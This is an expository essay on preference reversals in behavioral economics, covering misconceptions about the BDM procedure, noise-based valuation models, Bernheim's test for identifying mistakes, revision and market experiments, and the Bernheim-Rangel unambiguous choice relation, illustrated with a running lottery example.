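Some prices may be wrong because people misunderstand how the procedure pays, a problem Cason and Plott raised in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014). A person might treat the BDM procedure as an ordinary sale, in which the seller receives their asking price rather than the random offer.

This mistake can produce a reversal on its own. Suppose the P-bet is worth $8 to Ruth and the dollar bet $7, so she prefers the P-bet. She wrongly thinks that a sale will pay her the price *s* she names, and she knows that offers are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum *B*. To get the highest average gain from a ticket worth *c* to her, she maximises (1 − *s*/*B*)(*s* − *c*) by asking (*B* + *c*)/2. Experimenters sometimes set *B* at the ticket's own top prize. She would then ask $9 for the P-bet and $18.50 for the dollar bet, although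 her preferences are not unusual.

If both tickets had the same maximum offer of $30, she would ask $19 for the ticket that pays at most $10 and $18.50 for the other. The reversal would disappear, and the $19 price would reveal her mistake. An experimenter can therefore test for this error by varying the range of offers. The error can't explain all reversals, since they also occur with imaginary bets and under the ordinal payment scheme, where nobody sells a bet.

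It is harder to tell whether people misunderstood a question or understood it but found it difficult. In a 2024 paper, Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same pattern as the lotteries, and a person's errors on the mirrors strongly predicted how they valued the lotteries. Oprea takes this as evidence that lotteries are difficult to value as well as risky, and that some apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes caused by the difficulty.

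Banki and colleagues (2025) re-analyse Oprea's data in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and attribute the similarity to the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Those participants gave plainly worse options the higher value five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Their valuations may therefore reflect confusion about the instructions more than the difficulty of lotteries. Both sides agree that many of the stated values were mistaken, but clearer instructions would leave most of the problem in place only if Oprea's reading is right.

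### Noise that biases each task differently

Several recent accounts keep the idea of a stable preference but drop the previous section's assumption that noise averages out to zero. *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) models a person who has a consistent ranking but can't directly tell what a gamble is worth, so they compare it with one price after another. These comparisons can show whether the gamble is worth more or less than the price, but some are inconclusive, especially hard ones. The person is left with a range of possible values and states the middle of it.

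Suppose the dollar bet is really worth $7 to Ruth, but she can only narrow its value to between $4 and $18, so she says $11. The P-bet is really worth $8.50, and she narrows its value to between $7 and $9, so she says $8. Her stated prices reverse her true ranking, although she made the best estimate she could each time. The upper limits matter most here, because the P-bet can't be worth more than $10, but uncertainty about the dollar bet can extend to $30.

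The model measures how easy two options are to compare by a ratio. The numerator is the difference between their expected utilities. For the denominator, the analyst lines up the outcomes of each option from worst to best and averages the gaps in utility between them:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = |EU(*x*) − EU(*y*)| / ∫ |*u*(*F*ₓ⁻¹(*q*)) − *u*(*F*ᵧ⁻¹(*q*))| d*q*, with *q* running from 0 to 1.

*F*ₓ⁻¹(*q*) is the payoff of *x* at the point a fraction *q* of the way up from its worst outcome. A ratio of 1 means that one option is at least as good at every point, so the comparison is trivial. If utility equals dollars, each of Ruth's tickets is better than a sure $6 by $3 on average. The P-bet pays $6 less than the cash 10% of the time and $4 more 90% of the time, an average absolute gap of $4.20, so the ratio is 0.71. The dollar bet pays $6 less 70% of the time and $24 more 30% of the time, an average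 absolute gap of $11.40, so the ratio is 0.26.

The same team's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) had already used the difficulty of comparison to explain conflicts between choice and valuation. The new experiment compares valuation tasks with one another. Its 252 participants valued pairs of lotteries, one riskier and one safer, with equal expected values. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3, and another was an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. Participants answered in four formats, which should all give the same ranking.

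| The person states | Riskier lottery has a 2% or 4% chance of $30 | Riskier lottery has a 16% or 18% chance of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| an amount to win with a 20% chance | Riskier lottery valued higher | Safer lottery valued higher |
| a chance of winning $30 | Safer lottery valued higher | Riskier lottery valued higher |
| an amount to win with a 50% chance | Riskier lottery valued higher | Riskier lottery valued higher |
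| a chance of winning $40 | Safer lottery valued higher | Safer lottery valued higher |

No two formats gave the same pattern. For the pair with the 2% chance of $30, 66% of people contradicted themselves between the first two formats, and 73% between the last two. If everyone had a stable ranking and made unbiased, independent errors, at most half would have contradicted themselves in either comparison. According to the model, the first row arises because a 20% chance of $3 is trivial to express as an amount to win with a 20% chance. Expressing the 2% chance of $30 that way requires a trade-off between odds and money, and uncertainty pulls its value up towards the middle of the possible range. In the second row, the 2% chance of $30 is trivial to express and the 20% chance of $3 is difficult.

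An older account by Butler and Loomes also relies on imprecision. They assume that people are less certain of a value when the range of sensible answers is wider. That range is wider for the dollar bet when people answer in money, but wider for the P-bet when they answer in probabilities. For example, the chance of winning $40 that Ruth finds as good as her P-bet could be anything up to 90%, while the chance she finds as good as her dollar bet can't exceed 30%. So the finding that probability valuations favour the P-bet supports imprecision as much as scale compatibility. The health study gives imprecision somewhat better support, because people with more precise preferences had fewer reversals.

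In related models, the distortion depends on the task. In one by Khaw and co-authors, people adapt their bids optimally to their noisy perception of numbers, so the size of the stakes affects stated dollar values more than it affects choices. How choices are presented also matters. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, compared lists of choices between a gamble and various sure sums with the same choices shown one at a time. For small chances of a gain, people appeared risk-seeking in the lists but risk-averse in the single choices. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, a 2026 model by Bouchouicha and co-authors explains such gaps by the interaction between noisy perception of value and the demands of each procedure.

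All of these models assume a stable preference and attribute the inconsistency to error. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that the data don't require this assumption. A model could instead let the ranking itself depend on the question, though they argue that existing models of that kind can't produce the pattern in the table.

### Overpriced compared with what?

The diagnosis that Ruth overprices the dollar bet rests on comparing her price with her choices, so her brother can't yet conclude that her $11 is a mistake and that he should bring the P-bet. Suppose the ticket is really worth some sum *v* to her. Her price is *v* plus one error, and the $7.50 implied by her choices is *v* plus another. The two errors differ by $3.50 whatever *v* is. Her price is wrong if *v* is $7.50, but if *v* is $11, the price is right and her choices undervalue the ticket. Repeating the questions will give her brother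 a better estimate of the $3.50, but he still won't know how to divide it between the two tasks.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's design has the same limit, because the added questions about cash are also choices. It can show that the choices agree with one another, which is some reason to trust them, but Loomes and Pogrebna found that stated values were also highly consistent with one another.

The usual case for making choice the standard is partly conceptual. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, call a single pairwise choice the "gold standard" because a preference is by definition a relation between two alternatives. If someone makes one choice and receives what they picked, the analyst needs no further assumption about how they understood the payment rule, whereas any other method requires one.

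Their experiment with 571 online workers shows that the assumption can fail. Among those who faced a single choice between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, 23% took the gamble. Among those who saw the same choice as one line in a list, and knew that the experimenter would pay out on a randomly drawn line, 45% did. When the options were instead a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4, 30% chose the riskier option when it was presented alone and 38% when it was in a list, a difference that could be due to chance. Freeman and colleagues suggest that people are especially averse to risk when they can have something for certain. In a list, even the sure $3 is uncertain, because another line might determine the payment.

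There is also a practical argument for using choices: people choose between options far more often than they name certainty equivalents, which Bouchouicha and colleagues call a poor proxy for most real decisions. An analyst who wants to predict which of two tickets Ruth will pick should ask her to choose.

The definition is less helpful for deciding what is better for her, though. A preference is a relation between two things, but prices rank pairs of alternatives just as choices do, so this doesn't favour either source. A single choice avoids complications from the payment rule, but it may still reflect influences that people might regret. If Freeman and colleagues are right about certainty, so few people (23%) gambled because a sure $3 had a special attraction for the rest. The gold standard was supposed to settle questions such as whether that attraction is a taste to respect or an error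 to correct.

In *Is Choice the Correct Primitive?* (1993), Luce, Mellers and Chang questioned whether choice is more basic than valuation. In their theory, a person first assigns each gamble a certainty equivalent, uses those values to set a reference level, and recodes each payoff as a gain or a loss from that level before choosing. Suppose Ruth values the P-bet at $8 and the dollar bet at $11, and takes $8 as her reference level. The P-bet then offers a 90% chance of gaining $2 and a 10% chance of losing $8, while the dollar bet offers a 30% chance of gaining $22 and a 70% chance of losing $8. If losses count double, the P-bet scores 0.2 and the dollar bet −4.6, so she picks the P-bet although she values the dollar bet more highly. On this theory neither price is a distortion, and her choice depends on a reference level that would change if she had other bets to choose from.

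The theory shows that someone can explain a reversal without treating choice as the starting point, but it doesn't prove that her prices are the better guide. Li and Loomes give a more practical reason to doubt that choices should be the standard. They follow the convention of calling high stated values "overvaluation", but they calculate the annual rates of return implied by participants' answers. For the sooner payment, the rate is 49% from choices and 18% from stated values. For the later one, it is 23% and 11%. At 49% a year, a benefit of £100 in ten years is worth less than £2 today, while at 11% it is worth about £36. The stated values are closer to the rates at which people and firms actually borrow and invest, so a government that treated choices as the standard might discount future health or environmental benefits far too heavily.

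Evidence of bias also does not show that an answer is careless. In their review *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) argue that many biases may be the best response available to a mind that represents information imprecisely. Ruth's $11 could be a sensible estimate given what she was able to work out and still be too high. But it is too high only if, as the model implies, a stable value of $7 underlies it.

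Some causes count against an answer whichever task is the standard. If Ruth asked $11 because she thought she would receive the price she named, she was answering a different question, and her brother can ignore the figure without deciding whether choices or prices matter more. If the $30 prize weighed more because she had to answer in dollars, he needs a further premise to discount her price, perhaps that the units of an answer shouldn't affect what a ticket is worth to her. But a similar premise would count against her choice if the odds weighed more only because she had to pick one ticket.

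## Deciding which answers deserve weight

Ruth's brother would like to drop whichever of her answers is mistaken, but he can't identify it using the obvious definition of a mistake, a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. He would need to know Ruth's preferences first, and he can learn them only from the answers that aren't mistaken. Bernheim described this circularity in 2016 and proposed looking instead for evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

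### What makes an answer a mistake

Bernheim first distinguishes two kinds of judgment. A direct judgment compares outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, while an indirect judgment compares things that lead to those outcomes. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears without opening them. She has seen inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as full of bananas, so she picks it. Her mistake is in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not in her direct judgment about the fruit.

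On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information they have (characterization failure) and they would pick a different available option in a setting without that failure. The second condition matters because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma happened to like pears better than apples, the yellow box would be best for her despite her faulty memory. The definition isn't circular, because neither condition requires the analyst to know her preferences in advance.

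Some American visitors to London look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. A bystander who sees one of them step in front of a bus should pull him back. The bystander can justify this by pointing out that the man looked only left, says he thought the road was clear, and waits at the kerb whenever he notices traffic. Regret alone would be weaker evidence of a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and wishes she had picked the apples, she may simply feel differently now, whereas saying she forgot that the box held pears would connect her choice to a specific error.

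This standard gives analysts no grounds for overruling people's tastes. Bernheim argues that economic research has found many faulty indirect judgments but has never shown a direct one to be wrong. If Ruth understands both tickets and likes long shots, an analyst who would weigh the risks differently disagrees with her but has not found a mistake. A critic could reply that almost every judgment we observe is indirect, since people want even apples for the pleasure of eating them, and that human reasoning is poor enough to make all these judgments unreliable. Bernheim accepts that this would leave no answers to defer to, but he thinks the evidence suggests that the problems are confined to limited areas.

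### Two descriptions of one asset

Bernheim shows how the test works with two financial assets. Asset A is $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily. Asset B is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Asset A grows to $23.97 (10 × 1.06¹⁵), so the two payments differ by only three cents. Suppose Omar would pay up to $14 for A and up to $18 for B, and that $18 is what the payment is really worth to him.

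His lower valuation of A costs him something only when the price is between $14 and $18. Below $14 he buys either asset, and above $18 he buys neither. At a price just over $14, he turns down something worth $18 and loses almost $4, which is the largest possible loss. At $17 he loses $1. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $24, his expected loss is

∫ (18 − *p*)/24 d*p* = 4²/(2 · 24) ≈ $0.33, where the integral runs over prices *p* from 14 to 18.

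The expected loss grows with the square of the gap between his two valuations, so halving the gap would cut it to a quarter.

All of this assumes that the $18 is right and the $14 is wrong, but the gap between them isn't enough to establish that. The two descriptions might lead Omar to think about different aspects of waiting for the money, in which case both valuations could be sound. The analyst has reason to suspect the $14, because B states the payment while A requires Omar to calculate it. But before dropping that answer, Bernheim wants evidence that Omar doesn't understand the calculation, such as a failed test on compound interest. Omar's figures might also be a clue. Someone who forgets to compound would expect A to pay $10 plus 15 times 60 cents, or $19, and $14 is about three quarters of $19, just as $18 is three quarters of $24. If Omar passes the test, both valuations still count.

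Bernheim applies the same standard to published research. In 2009, Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when the posted price includes sales tax than when the shop adds the tax at the till. Their welfare analysis treats decisions made without tax-inclusive prices as mistaken. That is plausible, but their survey showed that shoppers knew about the taxes, so Bernheim thinks they asserted the misunderstanding without proving it.

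Sometimes neither answer deserves weight. In another of his examples, a man who knows nothing about finance saves nothing when left alone, but saves 10% of his income after he sees advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships. He doesn't understand the consequences in either case. If, after a neutral explanation, he would save 8% and would prefer saving 10% to saving nothing, the analyst can discard both original answers and still conclude that the advertisements help him.

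*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) used pairs of equivalent assets to test whether financial education improves decisions. Online workers valued ten future payments twice, once as a plain sum and once as an investment earning compound interest, without being told that the two were equivalent. Beforehand, some had watched a video about compound interest, while a control group had watched one about another investment topic. A second experiment added practice questions with automatic feedback for both groups.

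| Measure | Video only: control group | Video only: taught group | Video and practice: control group | Video and practice: taught group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about compound interest | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value of an investment that will pay $1 | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Average gap between the two valuations, per dollar | 24.4 cents | 22.9 cents | 25.7 cents | 18.6 cents |

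The two courses look equally good on the first two measures, since people in both learned the material and put a higher value on investments that most people undervalue. But only the course with practice reduced the gap by more than chance would explain. In the control groups, about 60% of valuations were too low when judged against the plain sums, and the rest were about right or too high. The video alone raised valuations whether or not they were too low, which helped some people and hurt others.

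Ambuehl and colleagues also tested the video's rhetoric and substance separately. Participants who saw mainly the rhetoric, including a remark about compound interest attributed to Einstein, raised their valuations about as much as those who saw the whole video, but their test scores hardly improved. Participants who saw only the substance did better on the test but barely changed their valuations. A correction can therefore move the average answer in the right direction without improving individual answers. So even if most people overprice dollar bets, Ruth's brother shouldn't subtract a standard amount from her price.

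The course with practice also raised the value people put on the plain sums, by 7 to 8 cents per dollar. This complicates using plain sums as the standard, because a lesson on compound interest should not change how people value a promise of $20. The researchers adjusted for this by measuring the gap as a share of the plain valuation, and the gap still fell by about a third, from 37.5% to 25.5%.

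The plain valuation can be useful even if it contains some errors. People who are too impatient, or who doubt that the experimenters will pay, undervalue the payment under both descriptions. In a simple model, Ambuehl and colleagues show that the true loss is then roughly the measured loss divided by *πβ*, where *π* is the person's confidence that the payment will arrive and *β* is a number below 1 that reflects excessive impatience. If *π* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.8, Omar's measured loss of $4 corresponds to a true loss of about $5.56. If a course doesn't change these other errors, the same factor applies with and without it, so researchers can compare courses without knowing that factor.

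### Testing Ruth's answers

Ruth's brother can use the same method to check whether she misunderstood the selling procedure. He could ask her how much she would receive if she named $11 for the dollar bet and the random offer was $15. The right answer is $15. If she says $11, she has confused the procedure with an ordinary sale, and her price meets the first condition for a mistake.

To check the second, he explains the rule and asks for a new price. If she now says $7, he can drop the $11. If she still says $11, the misunderstanding made no difference, and the price still counts. He also has to ask again about the P-bet, because her $8 came from the same procedure. He needs to check her choice in a similar way, since she may have picked the P-bet only because she misread the other ticket's 30% chance as 3%.

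Ruth may well pass all these checks, because several leading explanations of preference reversals don't involve misunderstanding. Even if she gives the $30 prize more weight when she answers in dollars, she still knows what the ticket pays and how often. Bernheim accepts that even in direct judgments, people may weigh the same considerations differently in different contexts. If she does pass, both of her answers deserve deference, and the analyst needs a criterion that still works when they conflict, such as the unambiguous choice relation.

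If Shubatt and Yang are right, she understands the dollar bet but can't work out what it is worth to her, so she names a figure in the middle of a wide range. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, classify such problems as optimization failures, in which a person understands the options but fails to identify or choose the best one. Their experiments suggest that a test of understanding misses many of these failures.

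In the main experiment, 999 people made choices between lotteries and filled in a table of the odds and payments for each option. Those who filled in the table just before choosing got only 11% of the tables wrong. When one option was a sure sum, people with correct tables chose it 75% of the time, compared with 67% for people with errors, so misunderstanding the odds or prizes doesn't seem to explain their caution. But participants also had to calculate and choose between sure sums, one of which was objectively better. Checking the tables for errors missed a substantial share of the wrong choices there, and it may miss at least as many among the lotteries.

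Bernheim and colleagues found broader tests less reliable. One test is to discount choices that people say they lack confidence in, but people often report low confidence because they don't know whether the gamble will pay off, or because the options seem about equally good. Another is to look for the same pattern of choices in riskless tasks, as Oprea did with his mirrors of lotteries. The patterns became much weaker when participants recognised that these tasks involved no risk.

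The researchers argue that wrongly discarding a sound answer is worse than keeping a faulty one, because an analyst can always add more tests. Ruth's brother should therefore keep an answer until he has specific evidence against it, although an answer that passes the tests may still be poor. The researchers also prefer to call a poor choice "improvable" rather than a mistake. A rough estimate may have been a sensible way for Ruth to save effort, but her brother might still do better for her if he has a free afternoon.

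### Letting people revise their answers

A more direct approach is to show people the conflict and let them resolve it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), 110 participants, mostly students, first considered six principles of rational choice, including transitivity. For each one, they decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves.

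About 85% of participants let the principle determine their choices. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with whatever was proposed, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that selects C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% accepted these opposites.

Participants chose between lotteries in problems designed to provoke violations. Those who had adopted a principle violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenters then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, drop the principle, do both, or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, dropped the principle but kept their choices in 13%, and left the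 conflict in place in 37%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. They reason that people know more when they see the principle and their choices side by side, so the revised answers should better reflect what they want. This supports treating consistency as something many people value, not just a convenience for analysts. But the experiment covered principles about choices between lotteries, not conflicts between choices and prices, and Ruth could want to be consistent and still not know which answer to change.

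The interviews by Lichtenstein and Slovic come closer to her case. There, most of the men changed an answer when pressed, but two refused.

People may also revise because they think they should. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the two main approaches to revision experiments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". But in 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that violations persisted even after people saw explicit arguments for the principles.

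In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the principle. These people may have had more errors to correct, or they may have been more willing to defer to a rule that sounded authoritative.

### Markets and money pumps

Experimenters have also tried making inconsistency expensive. In 1990, Chu and Chu put people whose choices and prices conflicted through a cycle of trades that lost them money, like the one that would cost Ruth $3 a round. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they carried the lesson over to new pairs of bets.

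Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson extended to hypothetical questions, where no one could lose money, and to lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. It mainly lowered the value people put on the dollar bet. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar effects just by describing money pumps to people.

These experiments provide some evidence that when people change an answer, it is usually their price for the dollar bet. But Loomes and colleagues doubt that the experiments reveal much about ordinary markets, where money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks. A repeated auction in which no one exploits people's inconsistencies is a better comparison.

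Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in second-price auctions. In a selling auction of this kind, the person who asks the least sells and receives the second-lowest ask. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and standard reversals were no longer more common than opposite ones. When people priced bets individually under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, the first-round results were similar to the auction's, but the fifth-round results were not.

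The design of the auction may have contributed to this result, which looks like evidence that experience removes reversals. The price is the second-lowest ask, which is below what most sellers want. If people who are unsure of a bet's value move their asks towards the last price they saw, their asks will drift down. The drift should be larger for the dollar bet, whose value is less certain, and this would reduce reversals even if nobody had corrected an error. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect and point out that asks in Cox and Grether's auctions did follow earlier prices.

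Their own experiment used the middle ask or bid as the price, which removes the downward pull. In groups of five or seven, 175 students bought and sold two bets, an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose once between the bets. Nobody played the bets between rounds, so they learned only the price and whether they had traded.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
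|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying price, dollar bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Standard and opposite reversals, using selling prices | 49 and 10 people | 42 and 19 people |
| Standard and opposite reversals, using buying prices | 39 and 10 people | 41 and 12 people |

The gap between selling and buying prices shrank, especially for the dollar bet. Among the traders whose answers set the market price, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by the last round. Reversals did not become rarer. When people sold, standard reversals made up a somewhat smaller share of all reversals, but the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Hardly anything changed when people bought.

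Loomes and colleagues suggest that markets correct people's misunderstandings of the market but not the way they form their values. Suppose Ruth knows that the dollar bet is worth $7 to her, but asks $11 because she thinks it pays to ask for more. If the market price is $9, she keeps a bet worth $7 that she could have sold for $9, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. But if the bet seems worth $11 to her whenever she has to put a price on it, she will be glad she didn't sell for $9 and will see no sign of an error.

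If this explanation is right, repeated trading removes some of the answers that Bernheim's test would exclude, namely prices that depend on misunderstanding the rules. Many reversals remain even after repeated trading.

### Does revision uncover a preference or produce one?

An analyst who trusts revised answers may assume that reflection or experience revealed a consistent preference the person already had. If that assumption is right, different ways of prompting people to revise should lead them to the same answer. An auction experiment casts doubt on this. In 2001, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler had groups of ten trade coffee mugs repeatedly. Buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less when the second-highest bid or second-lowest ask set the price, but the reverse happened when the ninth bid or ask set it. People's valuations therefore depended partly on an arbitrary rule of the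 auction.

The money-pump experiments are harder to interpret. People who lower their price for a dollar bet after hearing about money pumps may have realised that they never valued it so highly, or they may have learned that putting high prices on long shots can lose them money. Cherry and Shogren found that participants also lowered their valuations of low-probability lotteries outside the reversal tasks, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

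However, revision isn't arbitrary. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants overwhelmingly rejected the reversed principles, so they don't adopt every rule an experimenter shows them. Many people seem to want consistent choices before anyone points out a conflict, but they can want this without having a settled ranking of two particular gambles.

Ruth's brother could test this by asking her to reconsider in two ways. He could start from her choice and ask whether she wants to change her prices, and another time start from her prices and ask whether she wants to change her choice. If she settles on the P-bet both times, he has some evidence of a stable preference. If she keeps whichever answer he mentions first, he has probably helped create the preference he reports.

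A revised answer deserves the most weight when it responds to a fact the person had missed, such as how the random offer works. It then doesn't matter much whether the preference existed beforehand, because the earlier answer rested on a false belief. If Ruth changes an answer only because she dislikes being inconsistent, her brother can still respect her decision, since she considered both answers when she made it. But her change doesn't show that the answer she gave up was an error, so he has little reason to apply her revision to other people who gave the same pair of answers and never reconsidered them.

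### Matching the answer to the decision

Even when every remaining answer is well informed, the analyst may have a reason to favour choices. Bernheim doubts that people have a ready-made overall assessment of their well-being. He thinks they weigh up the different parts of their experience only when a task requires it, so the purpose of the task matters. A person choosing for herself selects an option to benefit someone, as a planner does. People reporting their happiness in a survey have a different purpose, so Bernheim gives their reports a secondary role.

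He makes this argument against survey answers, but it also bears on Ruth's prices. Her brother has to bring her one of two tickets, and she has already told him which she would take. That choice fits his task better than her prices do. The prices are real decisions too, but they determine whether she sells a ticket for a random offer, which nobody is making here.

However, a shared purpose shows only that Ruth's choice answers the right question, not that it answers it well. If she gave the odds more weight because picking one ticket called for a quick, simple reason, her brother needn't give them the same extra weight in a decision he can make slowly. A shared purpose is therefore more useful for deciding between two sound answers than for showing that one of them is sound.

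For compensation, the same principle seems to favour a different kind of answer. If someone destroys Ruth's dollar bet, a court has to find a sum of money that leaves her no worse off. The court can't work out that sum from her choice of the P-bet over the dollar bet, so it needs answers that compare the dollar bet with money.

Even so, the court may have reason to give her choices more weight than her stated price. Suppose Ruth says the dollar bet is worth $11, but in a series of choices between the ticket and cash, she switches to the cash at $7.50. The award is meant to replace her ticket with cash, which is closer to choosing between the two than to naming a price, even though the court also has to name a figure. If she would take $9.50 over the ticket, an award of $9.50 already gives her something she prefers to what she lost.

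In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, the average stated value of the dollar bet was almost three times the value implied by choices. Compensation requires an amount of money, but it doesn't have to be a price the person names, since it can be inferred from their choices. The case for using choices is weaker when the choices themselves are questionable, as with the very steep discounting that Li and Loomes found in choices about delayed payments. An official compensating people today for the loss of a future payment might have good reason to prefer the stated values.

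## Ranking options while leaving the conflict open

Suppose Ruth passes every test her brother can think of. She understands the odds, the prizes and the selling procedure, and after a week's reflection she still picks the P-bet and still puts a higher price on the dollar bet. He now has no grounds for dropping either answer. Bernheim and Rangel designed their unambiguous choice relation for cases like this. It ranks two options only if a person's choices between them never conflict, so whether it ranks Ruth's two bets depends on which of her answers her brother counts as a choice between them. If he counts both, it can't rank the bets, because her choice favours the P-bet and her prices favour the dollar bet.

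### Separating options from frames

The framework's basic unit is a choice situation (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options open to the person, given the information they have, and *d* is the frame. *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, which may contain more than one if some are tied. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations the analyst decides to take guidance from. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person is willing to choose something in every situation, and that every finite set of options appears in the domain with at least one frame.

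Almost any detail of a situation could go into the description of the options instead of the frame. But if "the P-bet, when Ruth picks it" and "the P-bet, when Ruth prices it" are different options, each appears in only one kind of situation, and a choice in one is no guide to any other. Bernheim and Rangel separate options from frames by imagining that a planner takes over the decision. Conditions that concern only the experience of the outcome stay the same, so they can be part of the option. For example, a planner who has to give someone a red car or a green car can ask which the person would choose, because the car has the same colour whoever picks it. Conditions that concern the act of choosing change with the chooser, so the planner treats them as part of the frame.

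When Ruth's brother collects a ticket for her, it has the same prize and odds as if she had collected it herself. The ticket he hands her is also the same whether she was picking a ticket or naming a price, so by this test the elicitation mode is a frame.

Ownership is harder to classify as either part of the outcome or just a condition under which the choice is made. Ruth set her prices as the owner of each ticket, and losing something she owns might upset her whoever decides to sell it. If so, the upset is part of the outcome, and her selling price includes compensation for it. That price would then be weaker evidence of how much she values a ticket she doesn't yet own. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line between outcomes and conditions in different places. Their theorems hold wherever it is drawn, so two analysts who disagree about a ranking can at least trace the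 disagreement to where each drew the line.

### What the criterion guarantees

The unambiguous choice relation, *P*\*, has a short definition:

*x* *P*\* *y* if and only if *y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) in the domain in which *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

If someone's choices are fully consistent, this ranking is the ordinary revealed-preference ranking. If they aren't, some pairs drop out, but the remaining rankings can't form a cycle. Suppose *x* ranks above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. The domain includes a choice from all three. The person can't choose *y* there because *x* is available, *z* because *y* is available, or *x* because *z* is available. They would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that they always choose something. The same argument rules out cycles of any length, so nobody could use the ranking to run a money pump.

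The criterion also never overrules a choice. If the person picks *y* from some set in the domain, nothing in that set ranks above *y*. A criterion that ranked nothing would also have this property, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs is the most discerning criterion that has it. If a rival criterion ranks *x* above *y* and theirs doesn't, then in some situation the person chose *y* although *x* was available. The rival overrules that choice, because it implies that the person should have taken *x*.

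Bernheim later strengthened the case by listing three requirements for a choice-based criterion. It should have no cycles. It should rank *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. And it should never imply that the person could have done better than an option they chose within the domain. Only *P*\* meets all three. This result depends mostly on the last requirement, which Bernheim defends by arguing that the analyst has already removed every identifiable mistake when deciding which answers to count, and so has no grounds for calling any remaining choice a mistake. Someone who thinks that many choices in one direction can outweigh a single choice in the other will reject this requirement, so the theorem gives them no reason to accept the criterion.

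An option can also be among the best in a set from which the person never picks it. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The criterion allows that taking nothing might be best for the shopper, who chose it from the full range, and that strawberry might also be best, since the shopper picks it whenever the choice is simple enough not to be overwhelming.

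Under two further conditions, *P*\* is Pareto dominance, the rule that a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off, with frames in the place of people. The first is that the domain is rectangular, meaning that it pairs every frame with every set of options. The second is that, within each frame *d*, the person chooses as if maximising a utility function *u*_*d*. Then *x* *P*\* *y* exactly when *u*_*d*(*x*) > *u*_*d*(*y*) in every frame. The analyst can use this rule without believing that a person has several selves. But the first condition can fail. In the standard model of self-control problems, the frame is the timing of the person's decisions, and a schedule that fits one set of options may not fit another.

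### Three versions of Ruth's problem

The criterion fails when the only data are Ruth's direct choice and her selling prices. If we treat her answers as decisions, she chooses the P-bet over the dollar bet, the dollar bet over $9.50, and $9.50 over the P-bet. Nothing in these data contradicts any of the three comparisons, so each looks unambiguous, but together they form a cycle.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a choice from every finite set. Ruth's brother doesn't know what she would take if she could have either ticket or the $9.50, and any answer would break the cycle.

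| Ruth's pick from all three | Comparison that drops out | Comparisons that remain |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $9.50 over the P-bet | P-bet over dollar bet; dollar bet over $9.50 |
| Dollar bet | P-bet over dollar bet | Dollar bet over $9.50; $9.50 over the P-bet |
| $9.50 | Dollar bet over $9.50 | $9.50 over the P-bet; P-bet over dollar bet |

In each case, her pick is the only one of the three that nothing beats. Her brother needs an answer to the missing question, which he can get by asking her or, as Bernheim and Rangel allow, by predicting it from a reliable model of her behaviour. Restricting the domain to choices between two options has some appeal, because they are the simplest decisions and people may process them most accurately, but the guarantee against cycles then no longer holds.

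Suppose Ruth's friend now offers her direct choices between each ticket and various sums of cash. She takes the cash over the dollar bet when it is at least $7, and over the P-bet when it is at least $7.50. Her choices from larger sets follow the same order, so she takes the $9.50 when she can have that or either ticket.

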